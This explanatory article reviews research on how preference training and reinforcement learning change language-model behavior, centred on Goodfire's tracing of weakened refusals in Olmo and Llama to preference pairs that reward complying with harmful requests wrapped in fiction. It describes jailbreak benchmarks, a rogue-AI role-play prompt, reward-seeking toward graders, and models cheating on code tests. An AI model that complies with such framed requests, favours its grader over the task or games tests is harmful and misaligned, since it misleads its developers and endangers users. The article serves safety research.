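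The existing test can't reveal some misses. Bhalla and colleagues used the same SAE to make the predictions and to check them, so a behavior that the SAE fails to represent would be missing from both. They also drew the prompts from Dolci. Those prompts are suitable for testing whether the dataset taught what it seemed to teach, but users will send other kinds, and what the model learned may affect its responses to them differently. Both R² values come from one model trained on one dataset, so they don't show how much the accuracy would vary in another training run.

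### Predicting changes in a model's values

Rajiv Movva and colleagues attempted similar predictions using SAE features to describe preference data, but they mainly predicted which of two responses people would prefer. Their concepts can explain those votes very well without showing which preferences a model will learn in training. They also relabeled harmful examples, and the model became safer, but this tested one deliberate change to the data, whereas Goodfire compared predictions with outcomes across many concepts at once.

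The study of how Olmo's values change during post-training is a closer comparison. Its researchers wanted to predict which values a model would express more strongly after training, such as "goal orientation" or "trauma responsiveness". They measured values with 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other without naming them. A language model judged how strongly each answer favored either value. The researchers then turned these judgments into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies DPO.

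To predict the changes, the researchers represented each value as a vector and measured how strongly the average training example pointed in that direction. For DPO, they represented each example by the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. They tried three versions of the method, based on the model's activations, training gradients and text embeddings, and compared the predicted ranking of the changes with the actual ranking. Most of the correlations were positive, but the researchers call the overall results somewhat inconclusive.

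Their comparison does support part of Goodfire's case against embeddings. Activations worked better for DPO, although embeddings worked better for SFT. In one experiment, training on faulty computer code weakened some of the model's safety-related values. The activations predicted these changes moderately well, but the embeddings contained no sign of them, presumably because the examples looked like ordinary programming tasks. The comparison used plain activations rather than SAE features, so the result supports using the model's internals but not necessarily Goodfire's method.

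The researchers also found that many of the 265 values rose or fell together, depending on whether the model had become more or less inclined to refuse. Someone who knew only that refusals would decrease could have predicted much of the ranking. Even after the researchers rewrote the questions to avoid prompting refusals, the changes in values still tracked refusal to some extent. Goodfire's feature clusters could well share a component of this kind, such as refusal, length or formatting.

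Two further experiments show that comparing chosen and rejected responses can lead to wrong predictions. In one, the researchers trained Olmo on preference data about harmlessness, and it became less safe even though the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. The researchers attribute this to the chosen responses being much less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself. Goodfire's pipelines compare only the two responses in each pair, so they would presumably have predicted a safer model.

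In the other experiment, the researchers trained Olmo on part of its own DPO data, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels reverses every difference without changing its size, so a method based only on these differences should predict equal and opposite changes. But the swapped labels, which made Olmo safer, produced larger and more predictable changes than the original ones. Olmo had already learned to be fairly safe during SFT, and reinforcing that training was apparently easier than undoing it. The size of a difference's effect can therefore depend on what the model has already learned.

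### Traits under reinforcement learning

Bhalla and colleagues expect their arguments to apply to other kinds of post-training, but they tested the predictions only for DPO. Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning has no ready-made pairs of responses to examine. The model generates its own responses during training, and a program or another model scores them.

A reward can still strengthen traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. In its simplest form, the change is

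$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here $z$ measures the trait in a response, for example 1 if the response opens with a cheerful greeting and 0 if not. The ratio $w$ is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the responses that training makes more likely tend to have the trait.

Suppose a model solves half of its coding problems, and 30% of its correct answers and 10% of its incorrect ones open with a greeting. Overall, 20% of its answers have one. If training rewards only the code and raises the share of correct answers to 80%, while the greeting rates among correct and incorrect answers stay the same, the overall share with a greeting rises to 26% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%).

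Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on language models trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. Their estimates closely followed the trait changes they measured in sampled responses. This covariance resembles Goodfire's chosen-minus-rejected difference because both measure whether a trait accompanies success. But the covariance depends on the model's current responses, which change as it learns, whereas a DPO dataset stays the same throughout training. Forecasting a whole GRPO run would therefore require predicting those changes.

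SAE features can also help researchers follow such changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features during a short training run and identified those whose activity correlated strongly with the reward, either positively or negatively. The features that grew stronger responded mainly to paragraph breaks, section formatting and the boundaries between reasoning steps. On two sets of math problems, the models improved a lot under strict scoring but only modestly under lenient scoring. This means that much of what they had learned was to format answers so that the scoring program could read them. The features' correlation with the reward doesn't prove that the reward caused them to grow, because any two quantities that increase steadily during training will correlate.

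On 3 December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantitatively describes which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The researchers want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause instead of suppressing each symptom. They report having verified the framework across reinforcement-learning setups and models, and hope that measurements will help settle the currently mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

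One such argument is about reward-seeking, in which a model comes to care more about pleasing its grader than about doing the task. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, an overview of its work, a July 2026 study found that reinforcement learning as companies use it in production increases reward-seeking. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3. The method is to use invented documents to teach a model what its grader likes and what another authority, such as users or the law, likes, and then check whether versions with more reinforcement learning are more inclined to side with the grader. In Olmo 3, they were not. This was a small project for a training course, so it is weak evidence against the effect in general, but it suggests that results from other models may not carry over to Olmo.

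The study of Olmo's values also found that those values changed much less during reinforcement learning than during SFT or DPO. The researchers suspect this is because the rewards come only from answers that can be checked, though Ai2 also has a language model score some answers. Goodfire may therefore have tested its predictions at one of the stages where Olmo's character changes most. But a developer who relies more heavily on reinforcement learning could see large changes after the point where Goodfire stopped measuring.

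## How was the weaker refusal of harmful requests traced to training examples?

Goodfire predicted from its analysis of Dolci that DPO would make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues found that all four models they tested became less safe. They trained the first three models in this table on Dolci and the fourth on the preference data from Tülu 3. Each cell gives the result before and after DPO.

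| Model | Safety score | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.849 → 0.758 | 15.7% → 21.7% | 88.8% → 98.8% | 0.404 → 0.434 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.874 → 0.830 | 12.0% → 13.2% | 89.6% → 98.0% | 0.541 → 0.629 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.904 → 0.815 | 9.0% → 14.3% | 90.0% → 100% | 0.588 → 0.698 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.911 → 0.775 | 7.4% → 19.7% | 88.4% → 97.6% | 0.507 → 0.623 |

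The capability column shows the average score on the 17 OLMES tasks. This average rose for every model, so a developer who checked only capability would have thought the training had gone well.

The apparent size of the safety loss depends on the measure. The safety score of Olmo 3 7B fell by 0.044, but its share of harmful responses rose by only 1.2 percentage points, a change so small that it might not recur in a second training run. The evidence is stronger for the larger models. Olmo 3.1 32B, an update of Ai2's larger model, gave over 50% more harmful responses than before, and the 70B model's rate more than doubled.

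DPO also reduced Olmo 3 7B's refusals of harmless requests that looked suspicious, from about one in ten to one in fifty. The models had become less likely to refuse requests in general, including harmful ones.

### What the safety score measures

The safety score is the average of five benchmark results. Most of the benchmarks include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

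StrongREJECT and HarmBench contain requests that a model should refuse. Bhalla and colleagues ran HarmBench in six versions. The requests are direct in one version and disguised in the other five, for example with persuasion techniques or with strings of characters, found by automated search, that work against other models. DoAnythingNow prompts instruct the model to play a character who has no rules. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. WildJailbreak wraps harmful requests in elaborate scenarios. It also has a harmless half, which Bhalla and colleagues left out of the safety score and reported separately as benign compliance, the fourth column of the table.

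For most of these benchmarks, the score is one minus the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get past the model's defenses. On the harmless half of WildJailbreak, the researchers used the attack success rate to measure compliance, so a "success" there presumably means only that the model didn't refuse. If the harmful half works the same way, a model that writes a villain's monologue with no usable instructions fails the test even though it wrote nothing dangerous. This could explain why Olmo 3 7B's safety score fell more than its harmful responses would suggest.

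Ai2's own results show a smaller problem. On a 100-point scale, its safety average for the 32B model fell by 3.2 points during DPO, while Goodfire's fell by 8.9. Ettinger and colleagues report that reinforcement learning then raised Ai2's average by only 0.6 of a point. For the 7B model, Ai2's average rose slightly during DPO, while Goodfire's fell.

They may have averaged different benchmarks, and they also tested different copies of the models. Goodfire's experiments started from Ai2's official SFT models, but according to the paper's appendix, the DPO baselines are Goodfire's own reruns of Ai2's recipe. Leon Bergen says in Ai2's September post that Goodfire could measure effects against the official Olmo checkpoints, which is true of the SFT models but not of the DPO baselines. A rerun is the better baseline for testing a fix, because the fixed and unfixed models then differ only in the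 fix. However, the evidence for the 7B regression therefore comes from Goodfire's copy and its choice of benchmarks.

### Stories that excuse harmful requests

Goodfire's researchers searched Dolci for the source of the problem and found pairs in which the prompt puts a harmful request inside a story or a hypothetical, the chosen response complies, and the rejected response refuses. In one example from Goodfire's June post, the chosen response goes along with a prompt that describes an invented world without real-world ethics, casts the model as a rogue AI, and asks it to find a dealer who will discreetly supply a certain substance.

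The trained model behaved accordingly. Goodfire gave it a prompt about a thriller writer who needs to describe a character's illegally modified handgun. Before DPO, the model refused and steered the conversation elsewhere, but after DPO it added disclaimers and tried to comply.

Some of these labels are reasonable, because novelists write about crime and a good assistant should help them. The harm depends on whether the response contains instructions that would work outside the story, which a preference label doesn't record. If the preferred response in the training data is usually the one that writes the fiction, the model can learn that a fictional frame is enough to make a harmful request acceptable.

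Such labels could arise without anyone at Ai2 preferring compliance, because Ai2 labeled many pairs solely by which model wrote each response. If Qwen3 0.6B answers an elaborate role-play with a stock refusal while Qwen3 32B follows the instructions, training on the pair rewards compliance. This is an inference from how Ai2 built the data, but Ettinger and colleagues' results make it more plausible. On Ai2's safety benchmarks, Qwen3 32B scored 81.6 when answering without a reasoning trace, compared with 92.1 for the 32B Olmo model after SFT. Ai2 was therefore teaching Olmo to prefer the responses of a less safe model. The study of Olmo's values discussed earlier found that this can make Olmo less safe even when the rejected responses are less safe still.

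This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest drop occurred in the 70B model, and Ai2 assembled the Tülu 3 preference data before it began pairing large models with small ones. OLMo 2 also became more compliant, and Ai2 built its pairs differently. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the best one became the chosen response. A judge that mainly rewards following instructions will often prefer a compliant answer to a refusal. Dolci also contains pairs chosen by a judge, so both processes may have contributed. Dolci is public, so anyone could count how many of the suspicious pairs came from each process.

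### Scoring a single pair

Bhalla and colleagues used a single direction in the model's activations to select the training examples behind the regression. They did not use the SAE features that had predicted the regression.

Goodfire's researchers gave the SFT model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, just before it would begin to answer. They subtracted the average activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones and scaled the result to length one to get the refusal direction, $v$. They computed a separate direction for each model, at layer 16 for the two smallest models, layer 21 for Olmo 3.1 32B and layer 26 for the 70B model.

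Next, they ran the responses in the preference data through the same frozen model and scored each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by its highest projection onto this direction:

$$s(x,y) = \max_{t \in y}\; h_t \cdot v$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's activation at token $t$ of the response. The pairs that should weaken refusals most are those with a large gap between the rejected and chosen responses:

$$g_i = s(x_i, y_l) - s(x_i, y_w)$$

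In an invented example, a rejected refusal scores 6.1 and the chosen response, which complies, scores 1.4. The gap of 4.7 puts the pair near the top of the ranking. If the labels were reversed, the gap would be −4.7 and the pair would be near the bottom. A pair of answers to an algebra problem might score 0.9 and 1.0 and rank somewhere in the middle.

The researchers built the direction from prompts rather than from responses that refuse or comply. The SFT model refuses most harmful requests, so its activations at the last token of a harmful prompt could reflect both that the request is harmful and that a refusal is coming. Bhalla and colleagues have good evidence that a direction built this way affects refusals. In steering tests on 200 held-out prompts, the refusal rate followed an S-shaped curve as they increased the steering strength. But a compliant response full of dangerous material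 might also score high on the direction, which would shrink the gap and hide some of the worst pairs. Taking the maximum over tokens could hide others, because a response that opens with a stern warning and then complies needs only one refusal-like token to score as a refusal.

More seriously, the gap doesn't show whether the refusal was right. Suppose someone asks how to kill a computer process, and the rejected response refuses while the chosen one helps. The gap will be just as large as in the story about the dealer, so this pair, which teaches the model a good lesson, ranks near the top alongside the dealer pair, which teaches it a bad one.

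The ranking also has no natural cutoff. Bhalla and colleagues tried removing the top 1%, 3% and 5% of pairs, or about 2,600, 7,800 and 13,000 pairs in Dolci. Dolci's safety datasets supplied about 27,000 prompts in total, so the 5% list is nearly half that long, and it may well include pairs with no harmful request.

### Did Goodfire trace the behavior to individual examples?

Goodfire's accounts differ on how precisely the method traces behavior to training data. Its June post says the method can track safety problems "back to individual datapoints" and shows which examples erode the safeguards, but the post's conclusion says only that it traces behaviors to "specific data clusters". In Ai2's post, Ekdeep Singh Lubana describes tracing regressions to the individual data points that caused them.

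The method scores examples individually, and a developer can read any of them, but the evidence that they weakened refusals comes from removing thousands at once. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the 13,000 top-ranked pairs and repeated DPO, the resulting model refused more harmful requests. The pairs therefore matter as a group, but a thousand of them could have caused nearly all of the weakening.

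No practical experiment could establish the effect of a single pair. If the 13,000 pairs caused the entire 5.3-percentage-point rise in harmful responses from Olmo 3.1 32B and contributed equally, each would have added about 0.0004 of a point. Retraining without one pair would not reveal an effect of that size, because two runs on identical data can easily differ by more.

Even for the group, the removal experiment leaves some doubt about the cause. Dolci contains pairs that favor refusal and pairs that favor compliance, so removing the strongest pairs that favor compliance would make a model more cautious even if the regression had come from somewhere else. In Olmo 3 7B and both larger models, removing the top 5% did more than undo the regression, as harmful responses fell below their level before DPO. A run with the same number of randomly chosen pairs removed would at least have ruled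 out the smaller dataset as the reason, but the paper's main safety results don't include one.

The evidence therefore best supports Ai2's more cautious statement that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to such examples. Removing the pairs Goodfire identified reduces the problem, and many of them visibly train the model toward the wrong behavior.

### Tracing a similar problem in OLMo 2

Goodfire's earlier study of OLMo 2 7B provides firmer evidence, because Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared removing pairs ranked by each of their three methods with removing pairs at random. They also defined the behavior more precisely. One of their prompts was a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The model never complied in 100 attempts, either before or after DPO. When they added "no more than 50 words" to the prompt, the SFT model still always refused, but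 the DPO model complied 95% of the time.

To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri first had Grok 4, a model from xAI, write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 for which only the DPO model, and only with a formatting instruction, produced something harmful. For each of these, they ran both models' responses through the SFT model and subtracted its average activations on the SFT model's refusal from those on the DPO model's compliant answer. The average over the 150 requests is a vector $b$ that represents the change in behavior. They represented each training pair by a similar vector $d_i$, the chosen response's activations minus the rejected one's, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction:

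$$\cos(b, d_i) = \frac{b \cdot d_i}{\lVert b \rVert\,\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Steering the SFT model with $b$ made it comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, but hardly affected it otherwise. The vector therefore captured this particular weakness, not just a general willingness to comply. The refusal direction in the later paper is less specific, but unlike $b$, developers can compute it before DPO.

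The five top-ranked pairs don't look much like the prompt about the competitor. In four, the user asks for crude or sexual comedy, and in the fifth, for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In each, the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses. Someone searching the data for misinformation or word limits would probably have missed them. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies, and some of those labels are questionable too. In one, the chosen response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

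Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, 8% of the data, reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. When Xiao and Aranguri instead kept these pairs and swapped their labels, the behavior fell by 78%, with a small loss on a math benchmark. This test is useful because the model saw the same texts as before and only the preferences changed. However, swapping also turns the pairs into 30,000 examples that favor refusal, so the larger reduction doesn't mean that they caused 78% of the problem.

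Xiao and Aranguri achieved the largest reduction, 84%, with a blunter method. They identified the four models whose chosen responses appeared disproportionately among the top-ranked pairs, then dropped every pair in which one of them had written either response. If all 20 models contributed equally, that would remove more than a third of the dataset. Each ranking method also produced a different set of four models. A developer who only wants a safer model may not mind, but the result does little to identify which examples were responsible.

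Ranking the pairs this way cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method, but that excludes the cost of building the vector. To build it, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 responses from each of the two models to each of the 8,000 requests, both with and without the formatting instruction, and had GPT-5 mini score all 3.2 million responses. At the price per response of the $500 language-model judge, the scoring would cost roughly $2,000. A more efficient search could probably find 150 suitable requests for much less, and a developer could reuse the vector on other datasets for the same model, but for a single investigation the judge may well be cheaper.

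### Estimating influence from gradients

The gradient-based method is an influence method, a more direct way to estimate how training on one example would change the model's behavior on a chosen test case. It compares the parameter change from training on a pair with the change that would make the tested behavior more likely. If the two changes point in similar directions, training on the pair should make that behavior more likely.

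Xiao and Aranguri adapted a method of this kind called LESS. They trained a small add-on to the model on 5% of the preference data, saved it at several points, and computed gradients for every pair in the full dataset. As test cases they used the same 150 requests, each with a harmful response labeled as chosen and a harmless one as rejected. This ranking did better than the activation method when they removed the fewest pairs, so it may have been better at finding the most damaging individual examples. But it estimates the effect of a small training step near a few saved checkpoints, not the effect of leaving one pair out of the whole run.

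Researchers often test attribution methods on data they have poisoned themselves, because they can then count how many of the planted examples a method finds. Xiao and Aranguri give *Concept Influence* (2026), by Matthew Kowal and colleagues, as an example. That paper combines influence methods with interpretability, and Kowal also co-wrote Goodfire's later paper. Such a count is impossible for Dolci, because nobody has a list of the responsible examples. Planted examples also tend to be more uniform than natural ones, so a method that finds them easily may do worse on a mixture of dubious comedy, crime fiction and needless refusals.

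### Changes that may have no matching examples

All these rankings assume that the training data contains pairs resembling the unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests that this isn't always so. As its title indicates, a model can become more prone to agree with users through preference data that is neutral on the matter. The experiments include Ai2's pairing of Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, the same pairing with the labels swapped, and several other combinations of models. If refusal behaves like agreement, some of Olmo's new compliance could come from the general contrast between large and small models, spread thinly over pairs about cooking or algebra, none of which would look suspicious on its own.

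An older Goodfire method avoids the problem by examining the model instead of the data. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath described it in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. At each token, they take the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens before and after training, and exaggerate the difference:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

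Sampling from the exaggerated scores makes rare new behaviors common enough to notice. In one test, Aranguri and McGrath trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. One in 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful, compared with one in 30 sampled from the exaggerated scores. Because the method exaggerates frequencies, it can show that a behavior exists but not how common it is. It also doesn't identify the training examples that caused the behavior.

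They also applied amplification to OLMo 2 1B during reinforcement learning, using a request for a hurtful remark in no more than 50 words. Before this stage, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts, and afterwards it complied about once in 100. Amplification revealed the change after only 5% of the training, when ordinary sampling still produced only refusals. The rewards at this stage come from answers that a program can check, so there were no preference pairs in which a refusal had lost to a compliant response, and a developer would have had no mislabeled pairs to remove. The test covered only one prompt and one small model.

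## How can training be changed so that a behavior is not learned?

Developers can keep a model from learning a behavior by removing the examples that teach it, or by keeping them and changing what the model learns from them. Bhalla and colleagues study four kinds of fix. Data filtering removes examples or words, inoculation prompting changes the prompts, activation steering changes the model's activations, and reward shaping changes the loss. They argue that all four account for the unwanted concept in some other way, so the model doesn't need to learn it to fit the preferences. They call this explaining away.

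The term comes from reasoning about causes. A wet lawn suggests rain, but much less strongly if you know the sprinkler was on. Similarly, a chosen response full of goblins suggests that people like goblins, unless the prompt asked for them.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the fixes on an unwanted habit they had planted in Ai2's data, working the word "goblin" into unrelated answers. Asked how long to boil an egg, a model with this habit might answer, "Seven minutes, or the yolk goblins will harden it." The habit refers to what Goodfire calls a real failure in the field.

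### Training as reweighting

In preference training, the developer wants responses with a high reward $r$ but also wants the model to stay close to its starting point, $\pi_0$. For a single prompt $x$, the quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_0$. To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution by multiplying each response's starting probability by its exponentiated reward:

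$$\pi_*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_*$, so $\pi_*$ is the best possible model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this known result.

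Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer to the egg question 90% of the time and a goblin answer 10% of the time, and the reward for the goblin answer is higher by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. With $\beta = 1$, the goblin answer's weight rises ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes the two answers equally likely. With $\beta = 2$, its weight only triples, to 0.3, so it appears a quarter of the time.

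Bhalla and colleagues then split the reward into concepts. Let $c_i(x,y)$ be a classifier's score for how well a response expresses concept $i$, such as helpfulness or accuracy. If the reward is the sum of the logarithms of these scores, then

$$\log \pi_*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

where $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. If one of the concepts is an unwanted one, $u$, a developer can subtract $\log c_u$ from the reward and leave the other terms alone. In the egg example, a goblin classifier might score the goblin answer 0.9 and the plain one 0.1. Subtracting the logarithms of these scores cancels the ninefold advantage, and the goblin answer goes back to 10%.

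### The independence assumption

The sum is valid only if the concepts are statistically independent. If half of all responses are playful, half mention goblins, and the two are unrelated, a quarter do both, which is the product of the two shares. If the playful responses are exactly the ones that mention goblins, half do both, and multiplying the scores counts one property twice.

Correlated concepts also make subtraction imprecise. Answers that mention goblins tend to be playful, so a goblin classifier is likely to give somewhat higher scores to playful answers even when they don't mention goblins. Subtracting its score then removes some of the reward for playfulness, which the developer may have wanted to keep. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the main failures of their fixes to correlated concepts.

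The derivation describes where training would end if it fully optimized the reward. A real run makes a limited number of small updates, and each one changes parameters that the model uses for many other things. A developer can therefore target a concept by subtracting it from the reward, but this doesn't guarantee that training will leave everything else unchanged.

### The four fixes

| Fix | What the developer changes | When | What the developer removes before use |
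|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Drops preference pairs or single words | Before training | Nothing |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a request for the trait to the prompt | During training | The added request |
| Activation steering | Adds a vector for the trait to the activations | During training | The vector |
| Reward shaping | Adds a concept score to the loss | During training | Nothing, because the loss is not part of the model |

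### Data filtering

To filter whole examples, a developer scores every preference pair for the unwanted concept and drops the pairs with the highest scores. If the chosen egg answer mentions goblins and the rejected one doesn't, the developer drops the whole pair, including anything useful in it, such as the correct boiling time.

Token filtering is more selective. Bhalla and colleagues take it from Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, who described it in early 2026. In the goblin test, a classifier scored each token, and each word took the score of its highest-scoring token. The researchers removed the words above a threshold, so the model could still learn from the rest of the answer. The method suits traits that consist of particular words. It is harder to apply to a trait like overconfidence, which can run through a whole response without any single word being responsible.

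The researchers didn't try filtering out whole examples in the goblin test. They had planted the goblin pairs themselves, so removing them all would have produced an ordinary training run.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer who uses inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the prompt and leaves the responses unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues' instruction for the goblins began, "Weave the word 'goblin' 3–6 times as colorful metaphors". A model that follows instructions is already likely to mention goblins after such a request, so it has little to learn from a response that mentions them.

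The effect follows from the DPO loss. Suppose the developer adds the instruction only when the model in training processes the chosen response, while the reference copy sees the original prompt. If the instruction makes the goblin answer 20 times as likely, the chosen response's log-ratio starts at $\log 20$ instead of zero. With $\beta = 1$, the pair's initial weight is 1/21, or about 0.05, compared with the usual 0.5. DPO therefore updates the model much less on this pair, as it would if the model had already mostly learned the preference. This smaller update does little to teach the model to give goblin answers when users later ask about eggs without the instruction.

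Two groups introduced the technique independently in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on short math problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model showed both habits even on unrelated prompts. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training and left it out afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction to the Spanish half only, it reliably answered in French.

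Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions didn't work, even when they closely resembled effective ones. They then taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and used "You are Bob" as the instruction. This worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly. A similar instruction about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect. They propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

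If the instruction works by making the trait more likely in advance, then instructions that elicit the trait more strongly before training should prevent it better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Inoculation Prompting*. In four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the trait and how well it prevented it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth setting, none of their instructions made Qwen 2 7B write code that cheated on its tests before training, but training with them still reduced cheating.

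That exception counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out. The loss depends on how much an instruction changes the probability of a cheating solution, and an instruction could make one a thousand times as likely but still too rare to appear in a sample. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model didn't follow the instructions because it hadn't been trained to. They would have needed to compare the probabilities of the cheating solutions with and without each instruction to find out whether the explanation holds there too.

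Inoculation doesn't always stop a model from learning the trait. Tan and colleagues found that certain prompts could still bring out inoculated traits fairly easily, and suggest that a model may learn to show the trait only when the context triggers it. Inoculating against Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capitals, although this didn't happen with Qwen. Both groups used only supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so Bhalla and colleagues had to adapt the technique to preference pairs.

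### Activation steering

In activation steering, the developer adds a vector for the trait to the model's activations. For the goblins, Bhalla and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write a goblin-filled answer and a neutral answer for each prompt in a set. As with refusal, they built the vector from the difference in average activations and scaled it to length one. During DPO, they added three times this vector to the activations, so the model was already more likely to mention goblins while it learned from the preference pairs. They removed the vector after training.

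Pushing a model toward goblins during training makes it mention them less afterward because its parameters have to learn less of the shift themselves. Suppose that fitting the data requires the activations to move three units in the goblin direction. In ordinary training, the parameters change until they produce all three units. If the vector supplies two, the parameters have to produce only one, which remains when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies three, nothing remains. If it supplies five, the parameters have to offset the extra two, and the finished model mentions goblins less than it did before training. Real networks are not this linear, but the direction of the effect is the same.

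Steering and prompting are closely related in this account. Bhalla and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Eric Bigelow and colleagues about how strongly a model leans toward treating a concept $u$ as relevant to its answer. In log-odds, the two kinds of influence add up:

$$\log \frac{p(u)}{1-p(u)} = b + e + \gamma m$$

Here $b$ is the model's starting inclination, $e$ is the evidence from an added instruction, $m$ is the steering strength, and $\gamma$ is the effect per unit of steering. If $b$ is −3, the probability is about 5%. An instruction that adds 2 raises it to 27%, and so does steering that adds 2. Using both raises it to 73%. A developer could therefore use either an instruction or steering to explain away the goblins, at least within the range where the formula holds.

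The technique comes from work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 and used the term "preventative steering" for applying them during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, when the vector is supplied, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues published the same year, instead deletes the concept from the activations during training, so the model can't use it to fit the data.

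Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on three models. They fine-tuned the models on data that taught either flattery or making things up, which raised the trait's expression to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, expression was between 28% and 95%, depending on the model and the trait. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the steering strengths for any one model and trait.

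The steering also affected refusals, which the researchers hadn't targeted. On Llama 3.1 8B, the vector for making things up only reduced that trait to about 95%, but it cut the success rate of attacks on HarmBench from 61% to 22%. Tang and colleagues suspect that the training data had weakened refusals and that the vector partly counteracted this. With the vector for flattery, the same model's attack success rate rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but the large ones suggest that a vector for one trait can also contain a good deal of another.

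A developer can also reverse the steering to strengthen a trait. If the vector pushes the model away from the trait during training, the model has to learn more of it to fit the data, and expresses it more strongly once the vector is removed. *VSPO* (2026) describes using steering for the same purpose in reinforcement learning, with vectors that vary a model's behavior during GRPO so that training makes the controlled behavior more persistent.

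In DPO, the developer must also decide which response to steer on. For refusals, Bhalla and colleagues first steered on chosen responses, but steering on rejected ones worked better. If the rejected response in a pair is a refusal, steering away from refusal makes it less likely from the outset, so the model has less to learn from the pair. The paper's main text describes steering "positively" on the rejected response, but the results list a strength of −10, which points away from refusal. Only the negative sign fits the DPO loss, because steering toward refusal would make the rejected response more likely, and training would push the model harder to stop refusing.

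### Reward shaping

With reward shaping, the developer changes neither the text nor the activations. Bhalla and colleagues give each response a score $s(x,y)$ for the concept, which can come from an SAE feature, a direction or a trained classifier, and add the difference between the two scores to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big] + \lambda\,\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

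The first bracket contains the log-ratios from ordinary DPO, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The framework calls for subtracting the concept from the reward, but the correction has a plus sign here because the loss treats each preference as the joint result of the model's implicit reward and the concept score. The more of the preference the concept score explains, the less the implicit reward has to explain.

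If the chosen egg answer mentions goblins, a positive $\lambda$ gives the pair a positive offset, and the model learns less from it. If another pair's rejected answer mentions goblins, the offset is negative, and the model learns more from that pair. To strengthen a concept, the developer makes $\lambda$ negative. Bhalla and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 4 to suppress mentions of goblins and used values from −0.5 to −5 to strengthen refusals.

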